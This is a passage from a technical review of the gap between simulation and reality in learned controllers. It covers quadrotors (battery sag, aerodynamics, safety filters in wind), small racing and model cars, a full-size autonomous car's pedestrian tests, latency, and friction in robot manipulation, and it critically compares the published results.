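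A battery has internal resistance, so its voltage drops when current flows, an effect pilots call sag. If the battery gives E volts at rest and has a resistance of R ohms, a current of I amperes leaves V = E − IR volts at the motors. The electronics that drive a racing quadrotor's motors usually don't regulate motor speed, so the same command spins the motors more slowly when the voltage drops. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, had to model this effect for Swift, a quadrotor that raced human champions.

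Thrust is roughly proportional to the square of rotor speed and power to its cube, so producing 20% more thrust takes about 31% more power. The extra current lowers the battery voltage further when the motors need more voltage to spin faster.

Sánchez Roncero, Andersson and Ögren (2026), in *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight*, measured the link between voltage and speed on a Crazyflie Brushless, a quadrotor that weighs 38 g. A motor's steady speed in radians per second is

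Ω = 880 × (uV)^0.80

where u is the duty, the share of the available voltage that the electronics pass to the motor, from 0 to 1. With thrust proportional to Ω², maximum thrust falls roughly as V^1.6.

Suppose this quadrotor has to fly a circle of 1 m radius at 3.84 m/s. Its thrust must hold it up and pull it towards the centre, which takes m√(g² + (v²/r)²) = 0.673 N, or 1.8 times its weight. Suppose also that its four rotors can together produce 0.90 N at 4.0 V, and that the plant model assumes the battery stays at 4.0 V.

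| Voltage at the motors | Top motor speed | Maximum thrust | Duty needed for the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 V (the model) | 100% | 0.90 N | 83% |
| 3.6 V | 92% | 0.76 N | 93% |
| 3.3 V | 86% | 0.66 N | 101% |

A battery with a resting voltage of 3.7 V and a resistance of 0.1 ohm drops to the 3.3 V in the last row when it supplies 4 A. The model has plenty of thrust to spare, but the real aircraft cannot fly the circle because its motors are saturated, meaning they are already at full duty and a larger command changes nothing.

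Many flight controllers compensate for sag by raising the duty as the voltage falls. This works well in the second row and fails in the third. It also hides the problem, since the aircraft responds normally until the duty reaches 100%.

The motors saturate earlier in a turn because all four also control the aircraft's tilt. If the circle needs an average duty of 95% and a tilt correction requires 105% from two motors and 85% from the other two, the Crazyflie's firmware subtracts the excess 5 points from all four. The motors then run at 100% and 80%, which mostly preserves the tilt correction but reduces total thrust by about 8%.

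### Fifty circles with a draining battery

Sánchez Roncero and colleagues, at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, built these effects into their training simulator. The simulated battery loses voltage gradually as it drains, drops further under load, and dips sharply when the load suddenly rises. The simulator also includes the motors' lag and the firmware's compensation and saturation. On recorded flights not used to fit the battery model, the typical error in predicted voltage was 32 millivolts.

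They compared three kinds of policy. "Stock" policies can request thrust up to the firmware's default limit of 0.73 N. "High" policies can request up to 0.92 N. "High-V" policies have the same higher limit and also receive the battery voltage, smoothed over 10 seconds. They trained three policies of each kind per task and chose the best in simulation, provided it failed or left the arena in fewer than 1% of runs at each of three battery voltages.

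The group then flew 50 circles of 20 seconds each on the real quadrotor, five or six per policy and speed, with no further training. At 3.36 m/s, all three policies stayed within about 4 cm of the path on average. At 3.84 m/s, the root-mean-square error (a kind of average that gives large errors more weight) was 14.26 cm for Stock, 8.53 cm for High and 7.23 cm for High-V.

At 4.08 m/s, which the researchers meant as a stress test, High-V still tracked best, but High did worse than Stock. That is odd if the thrust limit was the main obstacle, because High can request a quarter more thrust than Stock. Even without drag, the circle needs about 0.73 N at this speed, which is the most Stock can request.

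The simulator underestimated the tracking error on the real circles, even when the group compared only the stretch from 1.5 to 10 seconds of each run. To find out why, they replayed flights of the High policy in simulation. The voltage and the ratio of delivered to requested force both matched well. But total requested thrust was lower on the real aircraft than in simulation, and the real motors still saturated more often.

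The battery model therefore seems to be good enough, and something else caused the remaining error. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues suggest three possible causes without settling on one: errors in the estimated state, the controller's history (its accumulated past errors, for example), and moments (turning forces) that depend on the manoeuvre. More saturation at a lower total thrust suggests that tilt corrections used more of the motors' capacity than in simulation, which would fit any of the three.

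The gap was smaller in racing. The same three methods flew 27 races, totaling 252 laps, around twelve virtual gates without a crash. The simulator predicted the average lap time, about 5 seconds, to within roughly a tenth of a second. A racing policy chooses its own path and speed, so a small deviation matters little, whereas the circle required a fixed speed near the motors' limit. Over 20 laps, High-V took 95.24 seconds on average, High 99.76 and Stock 106.22.

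These flights show the value of a wider thrust limit and of a voltage reading. They don't show what a policy would lose by training at constant voltage, because all three policies trained with the battery model. The voltage reading helps by itself, since High-V's error at 3.84 m/s was 15% lower than High's with the same thrust limit. In simulation, the group also gave High-V a voltage recording from a drained battery while it flew with a full one, and its tracking became much worse. The reverse swap had a less consistent effect.

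A policy can also infer the state of the battery from how the aircraft responds. *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) trained a racing policy with an internal model of the aircraft that estimates the highest speed the motors can still reach. On a real quadrotor flying at up to 21 m/s, the policy adjusted its flight path as the battery ran down.

### Forces that a rigid-body model leaves out

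A rigid-body model like the one Hwangbo and colleagues used includes gravity and four thrusts. Moving air adds other forces and moments, which grow with speed. The survey *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023) treats aerodynamics, batteries and motors as parts of the basic model of a racing drone.

Rotor drag is the easiest to estimate. When a quadrotor moves sideways, each rotor blade meets faster air on one half of its turn than on the other. This imbalance produces a force against the motion that is roughly proportional to both flight speed and rotor speed. With the drag coefficients that Sánchez Roncero and colleagues used, and rotors turning at 2,300 radians per second, the force at 3.84 m/s is about 0.12 N, a third of the aircraft's weight. In the circle example, drag acts at right angles to the pull towards the centre, so overcoming it takes only about 2% more thrust, but the thrust has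 to point about 10 degrees further forward. A policy trained without drag would start with the wrong tilt and fall behind until it responded to the error.

The rotors also disturb each other. In fast forward flight, the rear rotors can fly through air that the front ones have pushed down, so they produce less thrust. If one rotor of Hwangbo and colleagues' quadrotor, 17 cm from the centre, lost 5% of its thrust in hover, the loss would be only 0.08 N but would create a moment of 0.014 N·m. Since the aircraft's moment of inertia is 0.007 kg·m², its angular acceleration would be 2 rad/s², and without a correction it would tilt by about 14 degrees in half a second.

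The controller corrects the unmodelled moment by speeding up that rotor. This uses motor capacity that is free in the model, so the motor can saturate.

Close to the floor, the air below a rotor cannot escape freely, so the rotor produces more thrust at the same speed. This is called ground effect. A textbook estimate for a single rotor of radius R at height z multiplies the thrust by 1/(1 − (R/4z)²), which adds about 7% at a height of one radius and less than 2% at two. If a policy is trained without ground effect, the quadrotor will push off too hard at take-off and float when landing. Most fast flight happens higher up, where the effect is negligible.

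### What Swift learned from 50 seconds of flight

Swift, built at the University of Zurich with Intel Labs, needed most of these effects in its simulator. *MonoRace* (2026), a paper on a later racing system, puts Swift's peak speed at around 22 m/s. Kaufmann and colleagues consider aerodynamic forces hard to derive from basic physics, so they fitted formulas to measurements from real flights on the race track. The formulas calculate forces and moments from the aircraft's speed along each axis and the average squared rotor speed. The simulator also contained a battery model and a copy of the flight controller that predicted motor commands to within 1%.

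They then corrected even this simulator with real data. A policy trained in simulation flew a quadrotor for three runs on the real track, about 50 seconds in total, while a motion-capture system (cameras around the track) measured the quadrotor's position precisely. They compared these runs with the model and recorded two kinds of error.

The first error was in the aircraft's estimate of its position, speed and tilt, which drifts during fast flight because motion blurs the camera images. The group modelled this drift as random and drew a new version of it for each training run. The second error was in the acceleration. For each simulated state, the program found the five most similar recorded states and added their average error to the model's acceleration. This correction needed only 800 to 1,000 samples. Training then continued in the corrected simulator for one-fifth of the original number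 of steps.

To measure the effect of leaving out such corrections, the group compared Swift's policy with three baselines in simulation, but not on the real aircraft. Two baselines were neural policies trained on a simplified quadrotor model with perfect knowledge of the state, one of them with domain randomization. The third was a conventional controller that followed a precomputed fastest path. All three completed the track when the test matched their assumptions. When the group added realistic aerodynamics, realistic estimation errors or both, none completed a single lap. Swift's policy completed the track every time, with slightly slower laps.

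This striking result overstates the value of the 50 seconds of data. The realistic aerodynamics in the test came from the same kind of fitted model that Swift trained on. The test showed that a policy trained on a crude model failed on a better one, which gives little evidence of how Swift's own policy would have flown with its fitted model and no further correction.

In the data-collection flights, the uncorrected policy flew three full runs on the real track, with motion capture supplying its position. The fitted dynamics were therefore good enough for the policy to complete the track when it had accurate position data, so correcting its faulty position estimates may have mattered more than correcting the dynamics. Domain randomization, at least with the ranges the group tried, did not keep the baseline from failing in the simulated comparison.

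Swift won 15 of its 25 races against three champions. In four of its ten losses it hit a gate, and in another four it collided with the opponent. Kaufmann and colleagues do not trace the gate collisions to a physical cause. Swift always flew for the fastest expected time, even when it was ahead, and a path close to the gates leaves little room for error in the model.

### A safety filter in the wind

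Wind is hard to model because it varies from place to place and minute to minute. In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) tested several controllers that have a mathematical safety certificate. They flew a Crazyflie 2.1, another 38 g quadrotor, in a 7.6 m/s wind from three large fans.

The certificate uses a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive while the aircraft is safe and zero at the safety limit. The aircraft had to stay at least 1 m from the centres of two obstacles, measured horizontally, so h is the squared distance minus 1. An ordinary controller proposes a command that follows the planned path, and a filter changes it as little as possible so that

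h″ + 6h′ + 9h ≥ 0

where h′ is the rate of change of h and h″ the rate of change of h′. The numbers 6 and 9 come from the settings that the group used in simulation. If this condition always holds, and the aircraft starts outside the limit without approaching too fast, it never crosses the limit.

The filter computes h″ from the plant model, so the certificate proves safety only for that model. Suppose wind that the model ignores accelerates the aircraft towards the obstacle at 1 m/s². When the aircraft is at rest at the limit, the filter permits a command of zero acceleration, and the wind pushes the aircraft past the limit. The filter commands an acceleration away from the obstacle only as h becomes negative, and this balances the wind when the aircraft is about 10 cm past the limit. The aircraft can stay there as long as the wind blows.

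Adaptive filters are meant to fix this by estimating the push from recent motion and including it in the condition. Pan and colleagues compared their own adaptive filter, which learns the push with a small neural network, with two existing ones that describe it with three learned constants. Their filter also finds the size that 90% of the last second's prediction errors stay under, and requires the condition to hold for any push within that margin of its estimate. The cautious baseline was a "robust" filter, which assumes a worst-case push and learns nothing. Each result is an average over five trials.

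| Controller | Time inside the limit | Lowest h |
|---|---|---|
| Robust filter, no wind | 0.00% | 0.07 |
| Robust filter | 0.06% | 0.02 |
| Adaptive filter, constant push | 53.01% | −0.14 |
| Adaptive filter, push varies with position | 53.14% | −0.11 |
| Neural, learning in flight from 500 samples | 1.43% | −0.23 |
| Neural, learning in flight from 2,400 samples | 0.38% | −0.01 |
| Neural, trained beforehand on 150 s of flight | 0.41% | −0.03 |
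| Neural, trained beforehand on 300 s of flight | 1.38% | −0.05 |

The existing adaptive filters violated the limit for more than half of the flight, by up to about 7 cm. The group attributes this to the filters' simple model of the push from the fans, which cannot follow sudden changes. This explanation is convincing because the aircraft repeatedly flew towards and away from the fans, and no single constant fits the push at both ends of the path. However, these filters had also failed in many of the group's simulations.

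The neural version is the better example of a sim-to-real failure. It never crossed the limit in simulation, in ten runs for each of six combinations of obstacles and disturbances. On the real aircraft, every variant crossed it, one by about 12 cm. Pan and colleagues write that the variant trained beforehand preserved safety throughout the experiment, but by their own measurements it also crossed the limit.

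The breaches are consistent with the guarantee, which covers the true push with a probability of 90%. The neural versions breached the limit at most 1.43% of the time. The hardware runs also used an approximate version of the margin, because the fully proven version had kept the simulated controller much further from obstacles. The group does not explain the remaining breaches. One possible cause is the delay in learning, since the network updates twice a second and the aircraft could move more than 30 cm between updates. The group also mentions that its estimates of the aircraft's state were noisy.

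The certified linear controller that failed in front of a fan in the August 2026 tests could not estimate the wind. With the robust filter, the simplest remedy, the quadrotor almost never crossed the limit, but it stayed about 27 cm away from the limit on average in the wind, compared with 13 cm in still air.

### Getting up after a fall

Wind also made a difference in *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning*, which trains a quadrotor with reversible rotors to take off from any resting position, even upside down, and hover above the same spot. During training, the researchers varied the thrust, inertia and sensor noise and applied random forces of up to 10% of the quadrotor's weight.

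| Test | Successful runs | Average drift | Average recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 95.04% of 5,000 | 0.35 m | 1.26 s |
| Real, still air | 10 of 10 | 0.53 m | 1.29 s |
| Real, wind | 8 of 10 | 0.84 m | 1.24 s |
| Real, added weight | 8 of 10 | 0.86 m | 1.43 s |

Drift is the greatest horizontal distance from the target during a run. The simulated and real success rates use different criteria. A simulated run succeeded if the aircraft ended within 0.5 m of its target horizontally and 0.1 m vertically. A real run succeeded if the aircraft did not crash, so some real successes might have counted as failures in simulation. The real averages leave out the runs that crashed. Even on the easier criterion, if the true success rate were 95%, the 20 runs with wind or added weight would include four or more crashes only about 1 time in 65.

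The group blames the larger drift mainly on the optical-flow sensor, a downward-facing camera that measures how fast the ground moves past. The simulator included the sensor's delay, noise and dropouts, but the real readings could become far less reliable than the simulated ones. Drift in still air was already 50% larger than in simulation, which supports this explanation. Wind and added weight each increased the drift by another 0.3 m. Either the sensor also missed part of that extra movement, or the disturbances pushed the aircraft harder than anything in its training.

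## Simulated results compared with track results for cars

Only a few groups have run learned driving systems both in a simulator and on a real car and compared the pass-or-fail results, such as whether the car stayed on the road or avoided a pedestrian. *Planner-Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* (2026) cites a systematic review of 38 studies, which found that researchers usually reported whether results transferred but seldom analysed the differences in detail. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) warns that the gap between simulation and reality can affect whether a car passes an individual test.

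### Four steering networks on a racing car

In *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Autonomous Racing*, Hamilton, Musau and colleagues (2022) compared reinforcement learning with imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy another driver's recorded commands. They used the F1/10 platform, like the researchers behind the formally verified cars, but tested their controllers without proving anything about them. The imitation learners copied pure pursuit, a classical algorithm that steers towards a point further along a planned path, which in this case ran down the middle of the track. The reinforcement-learning reward counted only progress around the track.

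All four networks had the same layout, with nine LiDAR distances as input and a steering angle of up to 34 degrees either way as output. The car drove at constant speed. IL learned from recordings on one simulated track, Porto, and IL-3 from recordings on three. The other two trained by reinforcement learning on Porto, one with DDPG and one with SAC, a later algorithm that favours varied commands during training. The group trained at least three networks of each kind and kept the best of each.

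Each network had 30 runs of up to 60 seconds in each simulated scenario. The simulated counts below come from the published percentages.

| Scenario | IL | IL-3 | DDPG | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porto, training speed | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 |
| Porto, half speed | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 | 2/30 |
| Porto, 1.5 times the speed | 2/30 | 1/30 | 30/30 | 6/30 |
| Porto with traffic cones | 30/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 | 1/30 |
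| Walker, a track with a fork | 30/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 | 30/30 |
| Barca, long straights and sharp turns | 5/30 | 0/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 |
| **Real car, real track** | **0/10** | **10/10** | **10/10** | **0/10** |

IL-3 had by far the best record in simulation. Apart from the runs with cones, it collided once in 150 attempts, though it had trained on all three tracks. On the real car, it hit the side of the track in every run, about 6 m from the start. IL never collided on the real car, although it collided more than twice as often as IL-3 in simulation.

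Speed in simulation was also a poor guide to results on the real track. DDPG covered 143 m of Porto in a simulated minute, compared with 121 m for IL, but crashed the real car after 2 m every time. SAC was the fastest in simulation and stayed ahead on the real track, covering 62 m in a minute against 54 m for IL, but it bumped the side of the track an average of 4.7 times per run. The group counted bumps as collisions in simulation but allowed them on hardware, because they did no damage and the competition permits them. Under the simulation rule, SAC would have failed on hardware too, and IL would have been the only one of the four to avoid collisions both in Porto and on the real track.

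Hamilton and colleagues think IL-3 overfitted to the simulator, where a car can safely keep 1 m from the left wall. They think SAC succeeded because its training data was more varied. They call both explanations theories and did not test them.

Crashes on the real track are harder to diagnose because the track was only 13 m long and had no simulated copy. A crash could come from the car's physics or from the track's unfamiliar shape, and the networks had already failed on unfamiliar shapes in simulation. Running all four networks on a simulated copy of the track would have separated these two causes.

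The simulated cars also drove faster than the real ones, and the difference is unexplained. The training speed was nominally 1 m/s, but the simulated cars covered 121 to 144 m in a minute, which is more than 2 m/s. The real cars that finished their runs averaged about 1 m/s. If the simulated car was twice as fast as intended, the real test was closest to the half-speed scenario, in which IL-3 and DDPG never collided, so excess speed is unlikely to explain their crashes on the track.

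### Corrupted camera images on a model car

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) had a much closer match between simulator and track in *Mind the Gap!*. They used the Donkey Car, a 1:16-scale electric car that steers from camera images, on an 11 m track 52 cm wide. Their simulator was a digital twin, a copy of this car and track. They built the simulated track from a photograph of the real one and matched the camera, the steering range and the throttle, for a top speed of 1.4 m/s.

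The researchers tested three published lane-keeping networks, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch. Each learned from 30 laps of human driving, with one copy trained on simulated laps and another on real ones. The study therefore compares the results of the same tests in the two settings and does not measure how well one trained policy transfers. All six networks drove 50 laps without leaving the road.

The researchers then corrupted the camera images while the car was driving. They used 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and changes in brightness, at five strengths each. With three networks, this gave 285 configurations, and they tested each for one lap in the simulator and one on the track.

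| Outcome of the lap | Simulator | Real car |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on the road | 88 | 79 |
| Left the road and recovered | 45 | 15 |
| Left the road for good | 152 | 191 |

The simulator and the track gave similar totals of clean laps, but their individual results agreed less well. Stocco and colleagues scored each lap by how badly and how early the car failed. The score was the same in both settings for 58% of configurations, worse on the real car for 27% and worse in the simulator for 15%. In a separate count of 86 clean simulated laps, 61 were also clean on the track, while in 21 the real car left the road and did not return.

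Whether simulation overestimated or underestimated the cars' real performance depended on how the images were corrupted. With changes in brightness, contrast or saturation, 18 of 45 simulated laps were clean, but only 7 real ones were. With reduced image resolution, the real cars did slightly better, completing 35 clean laps compared with 30 in simulation.

Deliberate attacks on the images also had worse effects in simulation than on the track. The attack adds one fixed pattern to every camera frame to push the steering to one side. Of 36 configurations, 16 were worse in the simulator and none were worse on the real car. The researchers suggest that noise in real images weakens the pattern. That is plausible, but the method computes each network's pattern from that network's training images, so the simulated and real attacks also differed.

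Before any corruption, the networks' steering commands were statistically indistinguishable between simulator and track, but the car's position on the road differed. The real car had no position sensor, so Stocco and colleagues trained another network to estimate its position from the camera images, with an average error of 2.3 cm. The real car's path had sharper angles and more frequent corrections. They list latency, friction, battery voltage and noisier images as possible causes, but did not vary them one at a time. They noticed that the car drove worse when the battery fell below 11.8 V, so they recharged it before that point.

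They also looked for a warning sign in the simulator. They ran each network many times on the same image, switching off random parts of the network each time, and measured how much the steering command varied. Among the 86 clean simulated laps, the 42 with above-median variation included 21 of the 25 configurations that failed on the real car. Testing only those 42 on the track would have saved about half the work but missed 4 failures. The researchers report this as 5% missed failures, which is a share of all 86 laps, but the 4 are 16% of the 25 real failures.

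### A hesitating pedestrian

Full-size cars take far more work to test. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, needed about eight people for half a day to set up, and another half day for around 25 runs. Their car was a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, and their simulator contained a digital twin of a test site in California.

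In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, stops, and walks on. A short program set the permitted ranges for the pedestrian's starting delay, the distance walked before stopping and the length of the pause. The safety property required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 m apart. The word "formal" in the title refers to these exact definitions. The method is falsification, which searches for violations of the safety property but does not prove that there are none.

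The search ran 1,294 simulated tests, and 2% violated the property. The group chose seven tests for the track. Two were unsafe in simulation, three were safe but had settings close to those of unsafe tests, and two were safe and had settings close only to those of other safe tests. A dummy on a motorized platform stood in for the pedestrian.

| Simulated verdict | Closest distance, simulation | Closest distances, track | Unsafe track runs |
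|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2.23 m | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe | 1.91 m | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginally safe | 4.05 m | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginally safe | 4.78 m | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginally safe | 5.85 m | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe | 5.45 m | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| Safe | 5.95 m | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Eight track runs repeated tests that were unsafe in simulation. Five of them (62.5%) were also unsafe on the track, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Another 15 track runs repeated tests that were safe in simulation, and 14 of them (93.3%) were also safe on the track.

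Fremont and colleagues describe only the car's perception system as learned. It uses deep neural networks to find obstacles in the LiDAR data. They replayed the recorded data to find out why each unsafe run failed, and they present their explanations as hypotheses. In the collision, perception had missed the pedestrian for at least a second. In another unsafe run, the prediction software wrongly expected the pedestrian to walk around the car. In the remaining four, the planner kept switching between yielding and overtaking. The networks therefore probably did not cause most of the unsafe runs, so this is a weaker example of a learned controller failing than the racing cars.

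Several things may have caused the differences between simulator and track. Someone had to start the pedestrian dummy by hand when a timer ran out. The car's starting position depended on GPS, the simulated LiDAR returned fewer points than the real one, and Apollo ran on different computers in the two settings. To remove the timing errors, the group simulated four of the track runs five more times each, using the dummy's actual movements. The simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the real road sloped slightly uphill.

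Fremont and colleagues measured the mismatch with the Skorokhod metric, which gives the worst deviation in position or timing between two recorded drives. The mismatch was 5 to 11 metres or seconds between track and simulation, and 1 to 4 between repeated simulations. The largest simulated margin in the seven tests was 3.45 m, too small to cover the mismatch with the track. They conclude that their simulator is not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

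### Why one agreement rate is not enough

Fremont and colleagues' simulated and track verdicts agreed in 19 of 23 runs, or 83%. The real car was safe in 17 of those runs, so a simulator that labeled every run safe would have agreed almost as often without finding any failures.

The share of simulated failures that are real determines how much track time and repair work goes to problems that may not exist, while the share of simulated successes that are real determines how far anyone can trust a pass. A false pass can injure someone. The Donkey Car study's published totals allow the same calculation.

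| | Failed in simulation, failed on the real car | Passed in simulation, passed on the real car |
|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues | 5 of 8 (62.5%) | 14 of 15 (93.3%) |
| Stocco and colleagues, corrupted images | about 91% | 61 of 86 (71%) |

The pattern reverses between the studies, largely because the tests differed in difficulty. About 72% of the corrupted laps failed on the real car, so a prediction of failure would often be right by chance. In the pedestrian tests, 74% of track runs were safe, so the same is true of a prediction of safety. Both simulators did better than chance in both columns, so their predictions were informative.

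The number of failures a simulator misses also depends on how many tests it passes. In the pedestrian scenario, 1,000 random tests would produce about 20 failures and 980 passes in simulation. If 62.5% of the failures were real, the simulator would have found 12 or 13 dangerous tests. If 6.7% of the passes were wrong, as on the track, it would have missed about 65. The estimate of 65 is probably too high, because ten of the 15 track runs came from tests chosen for being close to unsafe ones, and the only wrong pass was among those ten runs. But even an error rate of 1% would leave about ten dangerous tests undetected, nearly as many as the simulator found.

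### Three places for a gap to arise

Maghsoumi and Fallah (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing*, divide the causes of the gap into three layers. The physical layer covers tyres, friction, motors and the road surface. The "cyber" layer covers sensors and the estimates software makes from them, such as the car's position. The execution layer covers computing time, scheduling and the delays they cause. They argue that failures in racing rarely come from one layer alone, because small errors in each can add up when the car has little margin left.

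Their survey has no experiments, and the verified racing car is a partial counterexample because covering the reflective surfaces removed most of its crashes while changing only what the scanner measured. The layers are still a useful checklist. The reflections belong to the sensing layer, the battery in Stocco and colleagues' study to the physical layer, and Apollo's different computers to the execution layer.

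Maghsoumi and Fallah use the term "performance flip" for when a policy ranks first in simulation but does worse than its rivals on hardware, as the residual policies did on the quadrotor. They attribute it to training that exploits unrealistic features of the simulator, such as perfectly smooth dynamics. They give no worked example, but DDPG comes close. It was faster than both imitation networks in simulation but the worst of the four on the track. *Planner-Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* also cites an earlier study in which the ranking of controllers changed on a small-scale vehicle.

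One way to find the responsible layer is to replace the simulation one part at a time. For example, a real car can drive among virtual obstacles, or a real control computer can process simulated sensor data. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compared several such setups on a small car with a camera and LiDAR, using two driving systems. Both pure simulation and a setup with the real vehicle in the loop simplified important aspects of the real dynamics and sensing. Mixed reality, which combines real and virtual elements, made the sensor data more realistic without reducing safety or control.

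### From delay to lateral error

Latency in a car includes the time to take a scan, compute a command and turn the wheels. Suppose a car drives straight towards a right-angle corner at speed v, and its steering acts τ seconds late. It travels an extra distance vτ before turning, so its whole curve shifts forward by that distance. Once it has turned 90 degrees, the car is vτ closer to the outer wall than intended. For a turn through an angle θ, the lateral error is vτ sin θ.

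The policy then corrects the error, but each correction also arrives late. For example, suppose a car rolls without skidding and has 0.45 m between its axles, like the verified racing car. Its steering rule turns the wheels about 10 degrees for every 10 cm that the car is off its line, plus 1.8 degrees for every degree that it points the wrong way. Without delay, the car returns smoothly to the line. With delay, the outcome depends only on vτ, the distance the car covers before a command acts. The swings die out if vτ is below about 32 cm and grow if it is above.

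| Speed | Lateral error after the corner, 100 ms delay | Delay at which the swings start to grow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 10 cm | 324 ms |
| 2.4 m/s (the verified racing car) | 24 cm | 135 ms |
| 5 m/s | 50 cm | 65 ms |
| 8 m/s | 80 cm | 40 ms |

A car in the middle of a hallway 1.5 m wide has 75 cm to the wall on each side, and at 8 m/s a delay of 100 ms uses up all of that margin. At 1 m/s the same delay has little effect. Good results from low-speed hardware tests can therefore be weak evidence of how a policy will perform at racing speed. A gentler steering rule that takes twice the distance to return to the line tolerates twice the delay, but it corrects errors more slowly.

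A low average delay can hide occasional long ones. Suppose a car's computer usually takes 30 ms to produce a command, but one command in a hundred takes 150 ms. The average is about 31 ms, which appears safe in the table even at 8 m/s. But at that speed the car travels 1.2 m on an outdated command while it waits for the slow one, and at 50 commands a second this happens about every two seconds. Maghsoumi and Fallah argue for this reason that the slowest commands often determine whether a racing car stays stable. They recommend publishing the whole distribution of delays, and adding artificial delay in simulation to find how much makes a policy fail.

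None of the three comparisons measured latency separately. Latency can make a car fail in well-understood ways, and Stocco and colleagues' simulator left out the lag between a command and the car's mechanical response, but there is no direct evidence that latency caused any particular failure in these studies.

### Less grip than in training

Tyre friction limits how sharply a car can turn. A car moving at speed v needs a sideways acceleration of v²/R to follow a curve of radius R, and the tyres can supply at most μg. At 4 m/s, the tightest possible curve has a radius of 1.63 m when the friction coefficient μ is 1.0, and 2.33 m when it is 0.7. If a policy trained at μ = 1.0 attempts the tightest right-angle turn on a floor where μ is 0.7, the car will end up 70 cm too far out. To stay on the planned curve, it would have to slow to 3.35 m/s before the corner.

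*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (Vamsi, Zinage et al., 2026) studies this effect, but only in simulation. The simulated car has the dimensions and tyres of an F1/10 car and drives at 4 m/s through a cluttered track 50 m long and 4 m wide. A conventional planner proposes commands by trying 50 random possibilities at each step. A learned safety filter, like those on the quadrotor in the wind, then adjusts the commands. The learned parts assume a friction coefficient of 1.0, and the group lowered the friction of the simulated floor without retraining anything. A run counted as unsafe if the car hit an obstacle or left the track.

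| Simulated friction | Layouts tested | Unsafe, planner alone | Unsafe, with the learned filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (training value) | 200 | 12 (6%) | 0 |
| 0.85 | 16 | 3 (19%) | 0 |
| 0.70 | 16 | 7 (44%) | 1 (6%) |

The two lower rows come from a much smaller set of 16 layouts, and there is no result at normal friction for those 16 alone, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Still, the planner clearly got worse on those 16 as friction fell, with unsafe layouts rising from 3 to 7.

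The filter probably held up because its design includes a safety margin. It limits sideways acceleration to 0.8 g, which is 80% of what the tyres can supply at μ = 1.0. The tyres can still supply 0.8 g at μ = 0.85 but not at μ = 0.70, where the filter had its one unsafe run.

Vamsi and colleagues also tested a conventional filter, derived by hand for a no-skid kinematic model, and it did much worse. On the 200 layouts at 3.5 m/s, the car was unsafe in 58 runs with this filter and in 1 run with the planner alone. At 4 m/s, it was unsafe in 70 runs with the filter and 12 without. The filter's certificate was valid for the kinematic model, but enforcing it on a car with slipping tyres and slow motors caused far more collisions than it prevented.

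The learned filter also fails when the tyres reach their friction limit. At 6 m/s, the simulated front tyres saturate, so steering further no longer increases the sideways force, and the filter steers the car into the wall. Vamsi and colleagues list this limit and the transfer to a real car among their unsolved problems.

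## Robot arms and hands: contact and friction

A robot that handles objects depends on friction at every fingertip, and each contact can stick, slip or break off many times during one task, whereas a car reaches the limit of its tyres' grip only in hard manoeuvres. Developers usually report how often the robot completes the task, so most reported failures are dropped cups and jammed pegs rather than crashes.

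### Sticking, slipping and tipping

In the usual model of dry friction, two surfaces pressed together with a force N stick as long as the sideways force stays below μN, where μ is the friction coefficient. Beyond that they slide, against a friction force of about μN. The forces that a sticking contact can carry form a cone around the line perpendicular to the surface. This friction cone has a half-angle of arctan μ, which is about 27 degrees when μ is 0.5.

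If a gripper holds a 200 g cup between two fingers that each press with 1.5 N, friction at the two contacts can support up to 2 × μ × 1.5 N, where μ is the friction coefficient. The cup weighs 1.96 N, so the grip holds only if μ is at least about 0.65. A cup that stays in place at μ = 0.7 would slip at 0.6.

An error in μ can also change the kind of motion. Suppose a smooth fingertip slowly pushes a 500 g block, 6 cm wide and 15 cm tall, at a point 10 cm above the table. The block slides when the push exceeds μmg. It tips over its far bottom edge when the push exceeds 0.3mg, because the weight acts 3 cm from that edge and the push acts 10 cm above it. As the push increases, the block therefore slides if μ is below 0.3 and tips if μ is above 0.3.

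| Friction coefficient | Push needed to slide | Push needed to tip | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 1.37 N | 1.47 N | Slides |
| 0.32 | 1.57 N | 1.47 N | Tips |

If the simulator uses a friction coefficient of 0.28 and the real value is 0.32, the simulated block slides to its target while the real one falls over. A similar error in an aircraft's drag coefficient would change the drag by about 14%, which feedback can usually correct. Pushing at a height of 5 cm would keep the block sliding until the friction coefficient reached 0.60 instead of 0.30, but training only at 0.28 does not favor a lower push.

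Starting a surface sliding also tends to take more force than keeping it sliding. A finger driven through a stretchy tendon can therefore stick while the tendon tightens, jump forward and stick again, so a smooth command produces a jerky movement.

### How simulators approximate contact

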